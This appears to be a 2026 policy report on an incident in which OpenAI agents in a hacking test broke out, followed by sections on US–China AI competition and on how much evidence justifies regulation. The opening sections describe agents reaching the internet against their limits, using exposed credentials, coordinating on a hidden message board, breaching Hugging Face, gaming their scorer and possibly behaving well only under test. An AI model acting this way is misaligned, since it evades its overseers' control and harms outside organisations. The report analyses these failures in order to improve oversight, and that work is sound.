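- In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were exchanging messages during a test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July.
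- On 19 July, another alert led to the discovery of the agents' activity. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day.
- On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model, six days after reporting that all such work had stopped.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The attack had ended before OpenAI recognised it. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Over the following days, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

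OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards that protect its public products. It estimates that its current monitoring system, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, and a monitor works better against behaviour its designers have already seen. The June alert also shows that alerts do little good if nobody acts on them. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

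OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less inclined to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. If 2 per cent of 30,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 600 to six. That is a large improvement, but six agents could still influence many others. A single agent started the main message board in July, and about 1,200 ended up using it.

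### A smaller incident in May

Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had behaved similarly on much more ordinary work. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed an unavailable file of protein data left a note asking other agents for it, and more agents soon began leaving notes. On 26 May, agents in separate research work used exposed login details to set up a small web service on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the July attack.

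| | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Included a spreadsheet and a search for scientific data | A hacking test |
| Obstacle | Missing files, no internet access | Impossible tasks |
| Agents' response | Left notes, looked for ways onto the internet | Set up a message board, attacked other systems |
| Known result | Unauthorised use of accounts | A break-in at another company |

The comparison makes it less likely that the agents attacked only because OpenAI had asked them to hack something. Impossible or blocked tasks seem to have been a more important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

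But the two incidents aren't independent, because they involved the same company and some of the same infrastructure, and the main July model had trained while the earlier message board existed. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. This suggests the problem goes beyond OpenAI but doesn't show how common it is.

### Why passing a test may prove little

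A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave well only during tests.

The July agents knew that they were in a test and spent much of their effort working out how the scorer would judge them. They behaved badly because they expected the scorer to reward successful hacking. In a safety test, the same reasoning might have led them to behave well until the test ended. They also seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their written reasoning, and made little effort to disguise it. Investigators could therefore learn a great deal from that written reasoning, but they might learn much less from a model that expected them to read it.

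Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is unsafe. A safe model passes the safety test 95 per cent of the time. An unsafe one passes 60 per cent of the time, because it often recognises the test. Among 100 such models, 20 would be unsafe, and 12 of those would pass. Of the 80 safe models, 76 would pass. The chance that a model which passes is unsafe is therefore

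12 / (12 + 76) ≈ 14%

The pass has lowered the regulator's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe only from 20 to 14 per cent. A failure would be much more informative. Eight unsafe models and four safe ones would fail, so the chance that a failed model is unsafe is 8 in 12, or 67 per cent.

If unsafe models got better at recognising the test and passed it 90 per cent of the time, a model that passed would still have a 19 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the test would be almost useless. If they passed only 5 per cent of the time, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent. Regulators should therefore ask how often a test catches models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe. Developers seldom know how often it catches models that hide their behaviour well.

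Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again. If the results were independent, ten passes in a row would reduce the suspicion to well below 1 per cent. Tests that look like ordinary work, and monitoring in real use, give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

### Do critics have a simpler explanation?

Some critics think talk of lost control hides an ordinary failure by a company. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says basic engineering could have prevented the incident. She thinks OpenAI benefits from describing its models as autonomous because this makes them look powerful and the company look less responsible. A Lawfare article also found OpenAI's account of the failure more revealing than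 the agents' behaviour. The phrase "normal accident" in the title of Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) is an existing term for failures that are almost unavoidable in complex, tightly connected systems.

These critics are right about much of the engineering. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, let them share a service that they could misuse, left its monitors off and restarted the tests after a serious warning. But those faults mainly explain why the agents were able to get out. An adviser also has to explain the agents' attempts to find a way onto the internet, since an ordinary payroll program would not look for one just because a firewall was badly configured.

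Another objection, made in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026), is that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience, and that describing the incident as a conspiracy by an AI civilisation distracts from human failures. Text that looks like reasoning may also be an unreliable account of why a model acted. METR's findings about motives are especially open to this criticism because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

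This objection doesn't weaken the main evidence, which doesn't depend on what the agents felt or meant. Hugging Face recorded the break-in from its own side. An adviser can also state the concern as a prediction about behaviour, for example that agents given impossible tasks and several days to work on them will break more rules than agents given solvable tasks. Researchers can test that without settling whether an agent wants anything.

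Critics can also say that the test was too artificial to reveal much about normal use. OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of events. The strongest reply is that some of the same behaviour appeared in May during ordinary training. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an agent at OpenAI had left notes on how to escape the company's restrictions, apparently for later versions of itself. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the break-in, so they are weak evidence.

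OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested it might be the last one. That is a forecast about future models, which no investigation of July's agents could confirm. The sceptics' preferred remedies, such as better isolation and clear responsibility, are worth having even if the investigator is wrong.

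### What a safety case has to prove

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain requires the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to provide one, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that an installation is dangerous.

A developer could base a safety case for an AI system on any of the three questions. It could show that the system is too weak to escape, but July's events make this hard to argue for the strongest models. It could argue that the system would not try, but evaluation awareness makes that hard to prove. Or it could assume that the system will try, and show that people would stop it. This last argument is probably the most convincing for today's best models, because specialists can test the safeguards without trusting the model.

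If OpenAI had written such a case before the July test, it might have contained these four claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | Repeated attempts to get out, by specialists and by the strongest available models | Agents got out |
| Agents can't work together | Regular searches of every shared service for messages | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |
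| Staff would notice an escape | Unannounced drills, timed from the first forbidden act to the alarm | OpenAI uncovered the activity 11 days after agents reached the internet |
| Staff would stop it | A named person with the authority to end a test, and rehearsals | After the June alert, staff let the test continue |

The safeguards' failures also have to be independent. If three safeguards each fail once in 20 attempts and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). If one flaw can disable all three, they fail together once in 20. In July the agents used the same internal service to exchange messages and to reach the internet, so one weak point undermined the first two claims in the table.

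An outside reviewer should check the evidence, with enough time and access to look for what the developer missed. METR's investigators took no payment from OpenAI and saw over a thousand unredacted records, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. A regulator reviewing a safety case would need the power to choose its own questions.

A safety case should also state how long a model can work before the case no longer applies. In July, the longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. Evidence that a model is safe when it works for an hour therefore can't justify letting it work for four days.

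## Answering "Are other countries ahead?"

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and, by a small margin, the best models. China publishes more research and installs more industrial robots. There are no good public figures on which of them gets more out of AI in its offices or armed forces.

An adviser first has to find out what the person asking fears falling behind in. A general worried about a cyberattack needs to know about the best model a rival could use. An export control official needs to know about chips, and a finance minister probably cares more about how well firms use AI.

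### Ahead in what?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a yearly collection of comparisons. According to BestHub's summary, *2026 AI Index*, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the top American models in early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides most of the figures on chips and revenue.

| Measure | Latest figure | Who leads | Main weakness |
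|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 2.7% gap, March 2026 (BestHub) | US, narrowly | Newer models have come out since |
| Number of leading models | US 50, China 30, South Korea 5, in 2025 (BestHub) | US | Depends on what counts as leading |
| Large AI computing clusters | US about 75%, China 15%, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | US | Old |
| All AI computing power since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10%, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | US | Smuggled chips are hard to count |
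| Chip production | Huawei under 4% of Nvidia's output of computing power, 2026 (Epoch AI) | US | Nvidia relies on a factory in Taiwan |
| AI revenue | China's six leading firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | US | Cheap AI can be useful too |
| Talent | China has more papers, citations and patents, the US more high-impact patents (BestHub) | Mixed | Counts output, not people |
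| Adoption | No comparable figure | Unclear | China's 90% is a target for 2030 |
| Military use | No comparable figure | Unclear | Mostly secret |

Three estimates of China's share of computing power all put it far behind. The older estimate, 15 per cent, covers large groups of chips that work together, while the newer one, 10 per cent, uses customs records to estimate where all AI chips ended up, so China's share did not necessarily fall. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at about 11 per cent, based on who owns the chips and how much power they use.

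The American lead belongs mostly to companies. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The lead also depends on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war over Taiwan would therefore hurt the United States, though Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions.

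### A large gap in chips and a small one in models

Lags are easier to compare in months. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the United States has 7.2 times as much as China (72 / 10) and grew at that rate, it had China's present amount about 20 months ago:

log(7.2) / log(3.3) ≈ 1.65 years

With the older shares of 75 and 15 per cent, the lag is about 16 months. Chinese models seem to trail the best American ones by less than that.

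One reason is that no country uses all its chips to train its best model. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers use little of the world's AI computing power. Suppose the United States has 12 million chips and uses 2 per cent of them to train one model, while China has 2 million and uses 12 per cent. Each then trains its model on 240,000 chips, but China has far fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

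The shortage will matter more if AI agents take over AI research, because a country with six times as many chips could run far more agents. But the gap in models may stay small if new ideas are the bottleneck, or if China can keep learning from published work.

### Models anyone can download

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. People can use a *closed* model only through its developer or a partner. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often treat the lag of open models behind closed ones as China's lag behind the United States. The two lags are related but not the same, because American companies also publish weights and some Chinese companies keep theirs private.

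In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the lag of open-weight models at less than a year. The British AI Security Institute has found a shorter lag on cyber tasks. A shorter lag matters especially for these tasks because criminals can download open-weight models and often remove their safeguards, and developers cannot take the models back.

METR's time horizons show roughly how much less capable a lagging model is. If the horizons double every four months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long, one eight months behind a quarter as long, and one a year behind an eighth as long. A school that wants help with timetables may not notice the difference, but a team defending a power grid against the newest models would.

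These lags measure the time between public releases, so they miss models that companies have finished but not released. They can also make an open model look more capable than it is if its developer tuned it for the benchmarks.

### What intelligence services might know

Public data on smuggled chips leave large gaps that secret information could fill. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI, the difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but trade records can't show who received them.

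Epoch estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. Using the lowest and highest estimates instead gives totals of 1.6 and 2.9 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share could be about 9 to 17 per cent.

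An intelligence service might narrow that range by tracing shipments or watching data centres. It might also know how well an unreleased model performs, which military units use AI, and what a rival's leaders say in private about AGI. It is less likely to know whether the next model will be much better, because the developer may not know either.

Secret estimates can still be wrong, and few people can check them. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later helped to show that the United States was ahead. An adviser reading a secret estimate should ask which parts someone observed and which an analyst inferred, just as with a public one.

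### Are states racing to AGI?

The US government does describe a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and President Trump says the country is proud to lead the world in "superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But his administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. The defence law described earlier requires the Pentagon to study AGI and any pursuit of it by rivals, but doesn't order anyone to build it. These documents are good evidence of a race for leadership in AI, but much weaker evidence of a state race to AGI.

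The Capitol forum's report records the view that Chinese strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance.

Official statements may be intended to mislead, so an adviser should also look at what a country buys. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably buy every good chip it could. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, because it wants to develop its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his view that Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right,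 Beijing is accepting slower progress so that it can eventually rely on its own chips.

Chinese companies seem to be in more of a hurry. India TV's *China hits back at US over warning to American firms* describes them renting advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres to train better models. These rentals show strong demand for computing power, but a company might want that power to build AGI or just to run a popular chatbot.

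The clearest race to AGI is therefore between the companies that want to build it. China's government could still join if its leaders came to believe that AGI was close. Intelligence services should watch for that, but ministers shouldn't assume it has already happened.

### How the belief could start a race

Suppose two governments must each choose whether to test new models thoroughly or hurry. For each government, the best outcome is that both test, and the worst is that it tests while its rival hurries. The table shows one government's score for each outcome, and the rival's scores follow the same pattern.

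| | Rival tests | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| We test | 4 | 0 |
| We hurry | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival hurries, testing is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and hurrying is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Hurrying is better whenever *p* is above one third. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent will therefore hurry, because hurrying is worth 2.6 and testing 2.4, even though it would prefer both to test. When the rival notices, it has good reason to hurry too, and both end up with 2 instead of 4.

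In this example, evidence that the rival is being careful can prevent the race. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival is hurrying, testing is worth 3.2 and hurrying only 2.8. An exaggerated intelligence report could do a great deal of damage by making the rival seem more likely to hurry.

Better information would not be enough if each government cared most about winning. If hurrying alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a government would do better to hurry whatever it believed about its rival. The two governments would then need an agreement and a way to check that each was keeping it. Bessent's claim that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models suggests that Washington may see the situation this way. People who dispute the race picture and people who want to win the race may therefore disagree about the scores as well as China's plans.

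### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

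The United States and China use different names for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, in which the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference probably matters little while both terms cover the same technology, but it could cause trouble if the governments had to decide which systems an agreement covered.

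The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI start a major military operation without a person being involved, but VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

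Neither government has explained how the military agreement would work or how anyone would check it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour, with 18 seconds for each, could still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI.

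The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. By the start of December, neither side appeared to have published results from it or rules for the incident channel. Relations had also worsened. On 16 November, Washington restricted Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

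The incident channel could be useful even if the talks achieve nothing else. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. But officials can only pass on what they know. In July, a week passed before OpenAI linked the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, a hotline would not have helped that week unless OpenAI had already told Washington that it had a problem. So each government also needs a rule on how soon companies must report incidents to it.

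### Countries that buy their AI abroad

Most governments will never build a frontier model, and whether the United States or China is ahead may matter less to them than what either could do to them as a supplier. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe will own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2031, and that all countries outside Europe, China and the United States will together own about 11 per cent.

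The November chip rule shows how exposed they are. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington was aiming at Chinese customers, but a Malaysian firm that wants to build its own data centre now faces a licence requirement that its American competitor does not.

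Having data centres within its borders gives a country only part of the control it may want. Epoch's list includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that an Emirati company, G42, will build and run with several American companies. The chips would be in the United Arab Emirates, but a foreign company could own the models and decide when to change them.

A government that rents a closed model can test its answers, but it usually can't examine the weights, the training data or the developer's records of past failures. With an open-weight model, it can keep a fixed version that nobody abroad can alter or switch off, but it needs its own chips and staff to run it. The model may also have hidden faults, which researchers can't yet reliably find by inspecting the weights.

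Buyers can still protect themselves. A tax office could keep 500 old cases with known answers secret from the supplier and run the model on them every month. If the model normally gets 2 per cent wrong, it will make about 10 mistakes each month, and chance will typically change that number by about three. A month with 25 mistakes would be strong evidence that something had changed. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of new versions and report serious incidents. Small countries could share the cost of deeper tests.

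"How long could we manage if our supplier cut us off?" is a better question for these governments than "Are other countries ahead?" A hospital can start to find out by running on its reserve system for a day.

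## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to act

The health minister who is considering compulsory safety tests has to decide by the summer of 2027, when the evidence on AI and biological weapons will probably still be mixed. Her advisers can tell her how strong the evidence is, but whether it is strong enough to act on also depends on what the law would cost, how much harm it would prevent and what she could learn by waiting. AI researchers have argued about how much evidence is enough since at least 2024, when California's legislature passed a safety bill for frontier models and the governor vetoed it.

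### The case for a high bar

During the debate over that bill, seventeen researchers published a joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law could do more harm than good if its drafters did not understand the risks. For example, American and European rules applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and they found no solid evidence for the amounts chosen.

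They also wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the extra danger AI poses beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners measured this risk.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to their existing rules for computer systems until they understand AI's marginal risks. He pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He had also seen no meaningful example of deepfakes influencing the 2024 American election. In a podcast, a16z blamed uncertainty about regulation for developers publishing fewer open models, large companies gaining an advantage over start-ups, and researchers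 turning to Chinese models.

Casado has money at stake. He told Fortune (2024) that a venture capitalist is clearly biased, and that he should have a voice in the debate but not drive it. His interest doesn't make him wrong, and laws are often hard to repeal. But he did not hold the benefits of AI to the standard of evidence he set for its risks. He wrote that computers already diagnose better than doctors, a much broader claim than the Swedish breast-screening trial supports even now.

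His examples show that some warnings were wrong, which is a good reason to discount similar ones, but they are weaker evidence about stronger models. In 2024 he could fairly describe the discussion of marginal risk as largely hypothetical. That description still partly fits biology, but it no longer fits cyberattacks after the break-in at Hugging Face and the British tests in which AI took over a simulated company network.

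The seventeen researchers didn't say how strong evidence must be to meet a "high" standard, or what kinds could meet it. If only recorded harm counts, governments can't act until harm has occurred. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which state-commissioned experts published in 2025, also accepts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence.

### Can a demand for evidence stop people from gathering it?

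Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a government that waits for evidence may never get it, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it.

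They also argued that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Several years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence, especially since the models keep changing.

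Casper and colleagues compared calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, which demanded more research to delay regulation. They noted that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies, including Meta, that the 2024 statement did not list. Readers should have been told about these ties. But the comparison with tobacco is limited, because by the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry denied it. In 2024 the evidence about the worst AI risks was thin, so a researcher could honestly ask for more.

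Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process regulation* governs how they do it, like a requirement to list ingredients on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to hurry with process regulation, because that is how a government gets the missing evidence.

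"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes fifteen measures to help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, the paper found nine of them fully present in the European Union and one each in Britain, Canada and the United States.

Critics can object that process rules burden companies too. Casper and colleagues called the cost of registering a few extra companies "practically negligible", which is probably right for registration but less convincing for independent risk assessments, which are also on their list. If a company may not release a model until an assessor has finished, and there are few qualified assessors, the rule delays the model just as a temporary ban would. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already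 promised to do most of this, but that doesn't help a small start-up.

Another worry is that information collected under process rules will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their answer is sound as long as officials also collect information that could persuade lawmakers to relax a rule.

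The two groups of researchers agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 statement supported more transparency, a possible registry of capable models and early-warning systems. It reserved the high standard of evidence for policy that commits a government heavily. All seventeen signatories and three other experts published a follow-up in July 2025. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that its main idea was to use policy to produce evidence faster, so that a lack of good evidence does not paralyse governments. The group recommended incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by large developers, monitoring after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. These proposals overlap heavily with the fifteen measures, and the follow-up also listed the company ties.

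Casado and others would hold back new rules of any kind until the evidence is in. The need to produce that evidence is a strong argument against their position, because measuring marginal risk often requires data that only developers have. But more evidence helps only if it arrives before the decision and could change it. A minister who commissions study after study without saying what result would change her mind is postponing the decision.

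### Precaution

Some scholars would place the burden of proof on the people who want to use a new technology. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, describes this version of the *precautionary principle*. A government would first ask what evidence of benefit justifies spreading a technology, instead of asking how to manage its harms after people have adopted it.

Asking for proof of benefit is useful when a company is selling AI to schools, but it causes trouble as a general rule because delay can also do harm. Suppose a health service had refused to try AI in breast screening until someone proved that it saves lives. It would have had no trial and no proof, and its radiologists would still be reading nearly twice as many scans as they would with AI. Strict demands for proof, whether of benefit or of harm, can therefore prevent people from gathering evidence.

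A milder version of the precautionary principle calls for inexpensive precautions once the chance of harm is significant. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that this version can't be applied with confidence if nobody can confidently say whether the probability exceeds the threshold for "significant". The paper is about whether AI systems can suffer, but the same problem arises with weapons or loss of control.

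Officials can avoid much of the difficulty by treating well-documented harms differently from uncertain ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends immediate safeguards against harms that have already occurred, such as fraud, and monitoring for those that are still emerging. Ministers still have to decide how much to spend on addressing emerging harms that may never occur.

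### When a measure is worth its cost

The simplest rule is to act when

probability of the harm × loss averted > cost of acting

Suppose an AI-related disaster would cost a country £100 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of happening. A law costing £2 billion would avert half the loss. The law is worth passing because it prevents an expected loss of £2.5 billion (0.05 × £50 billion). It would not be worth passing if the chance of disaster were below 4 per cent (£2 billion / £50 billion).

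The health minister already used this rule, without writing it down, when she set a 10 per cent threshold for supporting compulsory tests. That threshold implies she thinks the tests would cost about a tenth as much as the harm they would avert.

The rule also explains why a single high standard of evidence for all AI policy makes little sense. A ban that cost £20 billion and averted the same £50 billion would be justified only if the chance was above 40 per cent. An incident-reporting scheme that cost £0.1 billion and helped avert £5 billion would be justified if the chance was above 2 per cent. Evidence that is too weak to justify the ban can therefore be more than enough to justify the reporting scheme.

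### What waiting is worth

So far the minister has compared acting now with never acting. She can also wait, learn more and then decide. In the same example, the expected costs of acting now and never acting are:

Act now: 2 + 0.05 × 50 = £4.5 billion

Never act: 0.05 × 100 = £5 billion

Now suppose that research will show for certain whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the government saves the cost of the law. If it is, the government passes the law late and averts a smaller share of the loss, *f*:

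Wait: 0.05 × [2 + 100 × (1 − *f*)] = 5.1 − 5*f*

Waiting costs less than acting now when 5.1 − 5*f* is below 4.5, that is, when *f* is above 0.12. The minister should therefore wait if the delayed law would still avert more than 12 per cent of the loss. The law would avert 50 per cent if it were passed now, so waiting is still better even if the delay removes about three-quarters of its effect.

There is a 95 per cent chance that the danger is not real and the law would be wasted. Waiting would save £2 billion in that case, or £1.9 billion on average. If the answer comes without delay, this average saving is the *value of information*, meaning how much better the decision is expected to turn out if the minister learns the answer first. Research that costs more than £1.9 billion would not be worth buying.

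The result depends heavily on the probability:

| Chance of the disaster | Cost of acting now | Cost of never acting | Waiting is better if the late law averts more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £4 billion | £4 billion | 2% of the loss |
| 5% | £4.5 billion | £5 billion | 12% |
| 10% | £7 billion | £10 billion | 32% |
| 20% | £12 billion | £20 billion | 42% |
| 40% | £22 billion | £40 billion | 47% |

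At 40 per cent, the minister should wait only if the delay would hardly weaken the law.

Perfect information is also unrealistic. Suppose the research detects a real danger only 60 per cent of the time, and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is none. Waiting then costs 5.25 − 3*f*, and is better than acting now only if the late law averts more than 25 per cent of the loss, about twice the earlier figure. Even a 60 per cent detection rate may be optimistic for a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

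The minister can also reduce the cost of a mistake by passing a law now that she can repeal as soon as the danger turns out to be unreal. A mistake might cost £0.5 billion instead of £2 billion, which lowers the expected cost of acting now to about £3.1 billion. With perfect information, waiting is then better only if the late law averts more than 40 per cent of the loss. A law with an expiry date therefore needs less evidence than a permanent one, and the 2024 researchers were right to worry about commitment in particular.

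The example can also be used to test the argument for rules that produce evidence. Suppose that, without reports from companies, the government would learn of the danger so late that the law averted only 10 per cent of the loss. Waiting would then cost £4.6 billion, slightly more than acting now. If a reporting rule costing £0.2 billion gave the government an earlier answer, and the law could then avert 40 per cent, the total would be £3.3 billion, less than either acting now or waiting without reports. The rule would lose this advantage if companies filed useless reports or officials had no staff to read them.

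### Where such sums mislead

All the inputs above are invented, and for the largest AI risks the real estimates are not much more reliable. With a threshold of 4 per cent, the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of existential risk would act and the sceptical group would not, and the minister can't use the formula to determine which group is right. An adviser should use the formula to work out how likely the danger would have to be for the decision to change.

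The formula also assumes that a country can average out every loss over time. An insurer can do this because it covers thousands of houses, but a country that loses an irreplaceable institution, or a million people, cannot recover the loss in luckier years. A cautious government may therefore reasonably pay more than the formula would justify to avoid an irreversible loss. But if the loss is large enough, almost any measure is justified under the formula. If the disaster cost a million billion pounds, the £2 billion law would be justified at a chance of one in 250,000, which nobody can distinguish from one in 250 million.

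Waiting can have irreversible effects too. Once an open-weight model has been released, a government can no longer keep it out of circulation. The effects of early rules may also be hard to undo, for example if the rules drive small developers out of business.

The people who bear the burden of acting are often not the people who benefit. Suppose a company would have to pay the whole £2 billion but would suffer only a tenth of the disaster's cost. Acting would save it an expected £0.25 billion, so it would refuse, although the country as a whole would gain. Compulsory tests have the opposite problem if they delay a medicine, since much of the harm falls on patients, who have little say. A total doesn't show these differences, so an adviser should list who gains and who loses under each option and let the minister judge whether the division is fair.

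### Getting evidence that only companies have

Developers know how their unreleased models perform, how often their agents break rules and what their staff worry about. Governments have several ways to get this information, but few can force a company to hand it over.

| Route | What it can reveal | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures that the company has noticed | Compulsory in the EU for the most capable models |
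| Information requests | Documents, test methods, answers to specific questions | EU power since August, with fines |
| Audits and official evaluations | What outsiders find when they examine the model | EU power since August |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, internal records, staff opinions | Promises by companies |
| Whistleblowers | What managers leave out | Protection depends on the country |
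| White House accord | Internal controls and an external auditor's view of them | None |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Commission had received such reports but still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing.

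Even when companies must report incidents, they can report only the ones they find. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. A company that had not searched would have had nothing to report and might have looked safer. Regulators should therefore ask how each company searches for incidents as well as how many it found.

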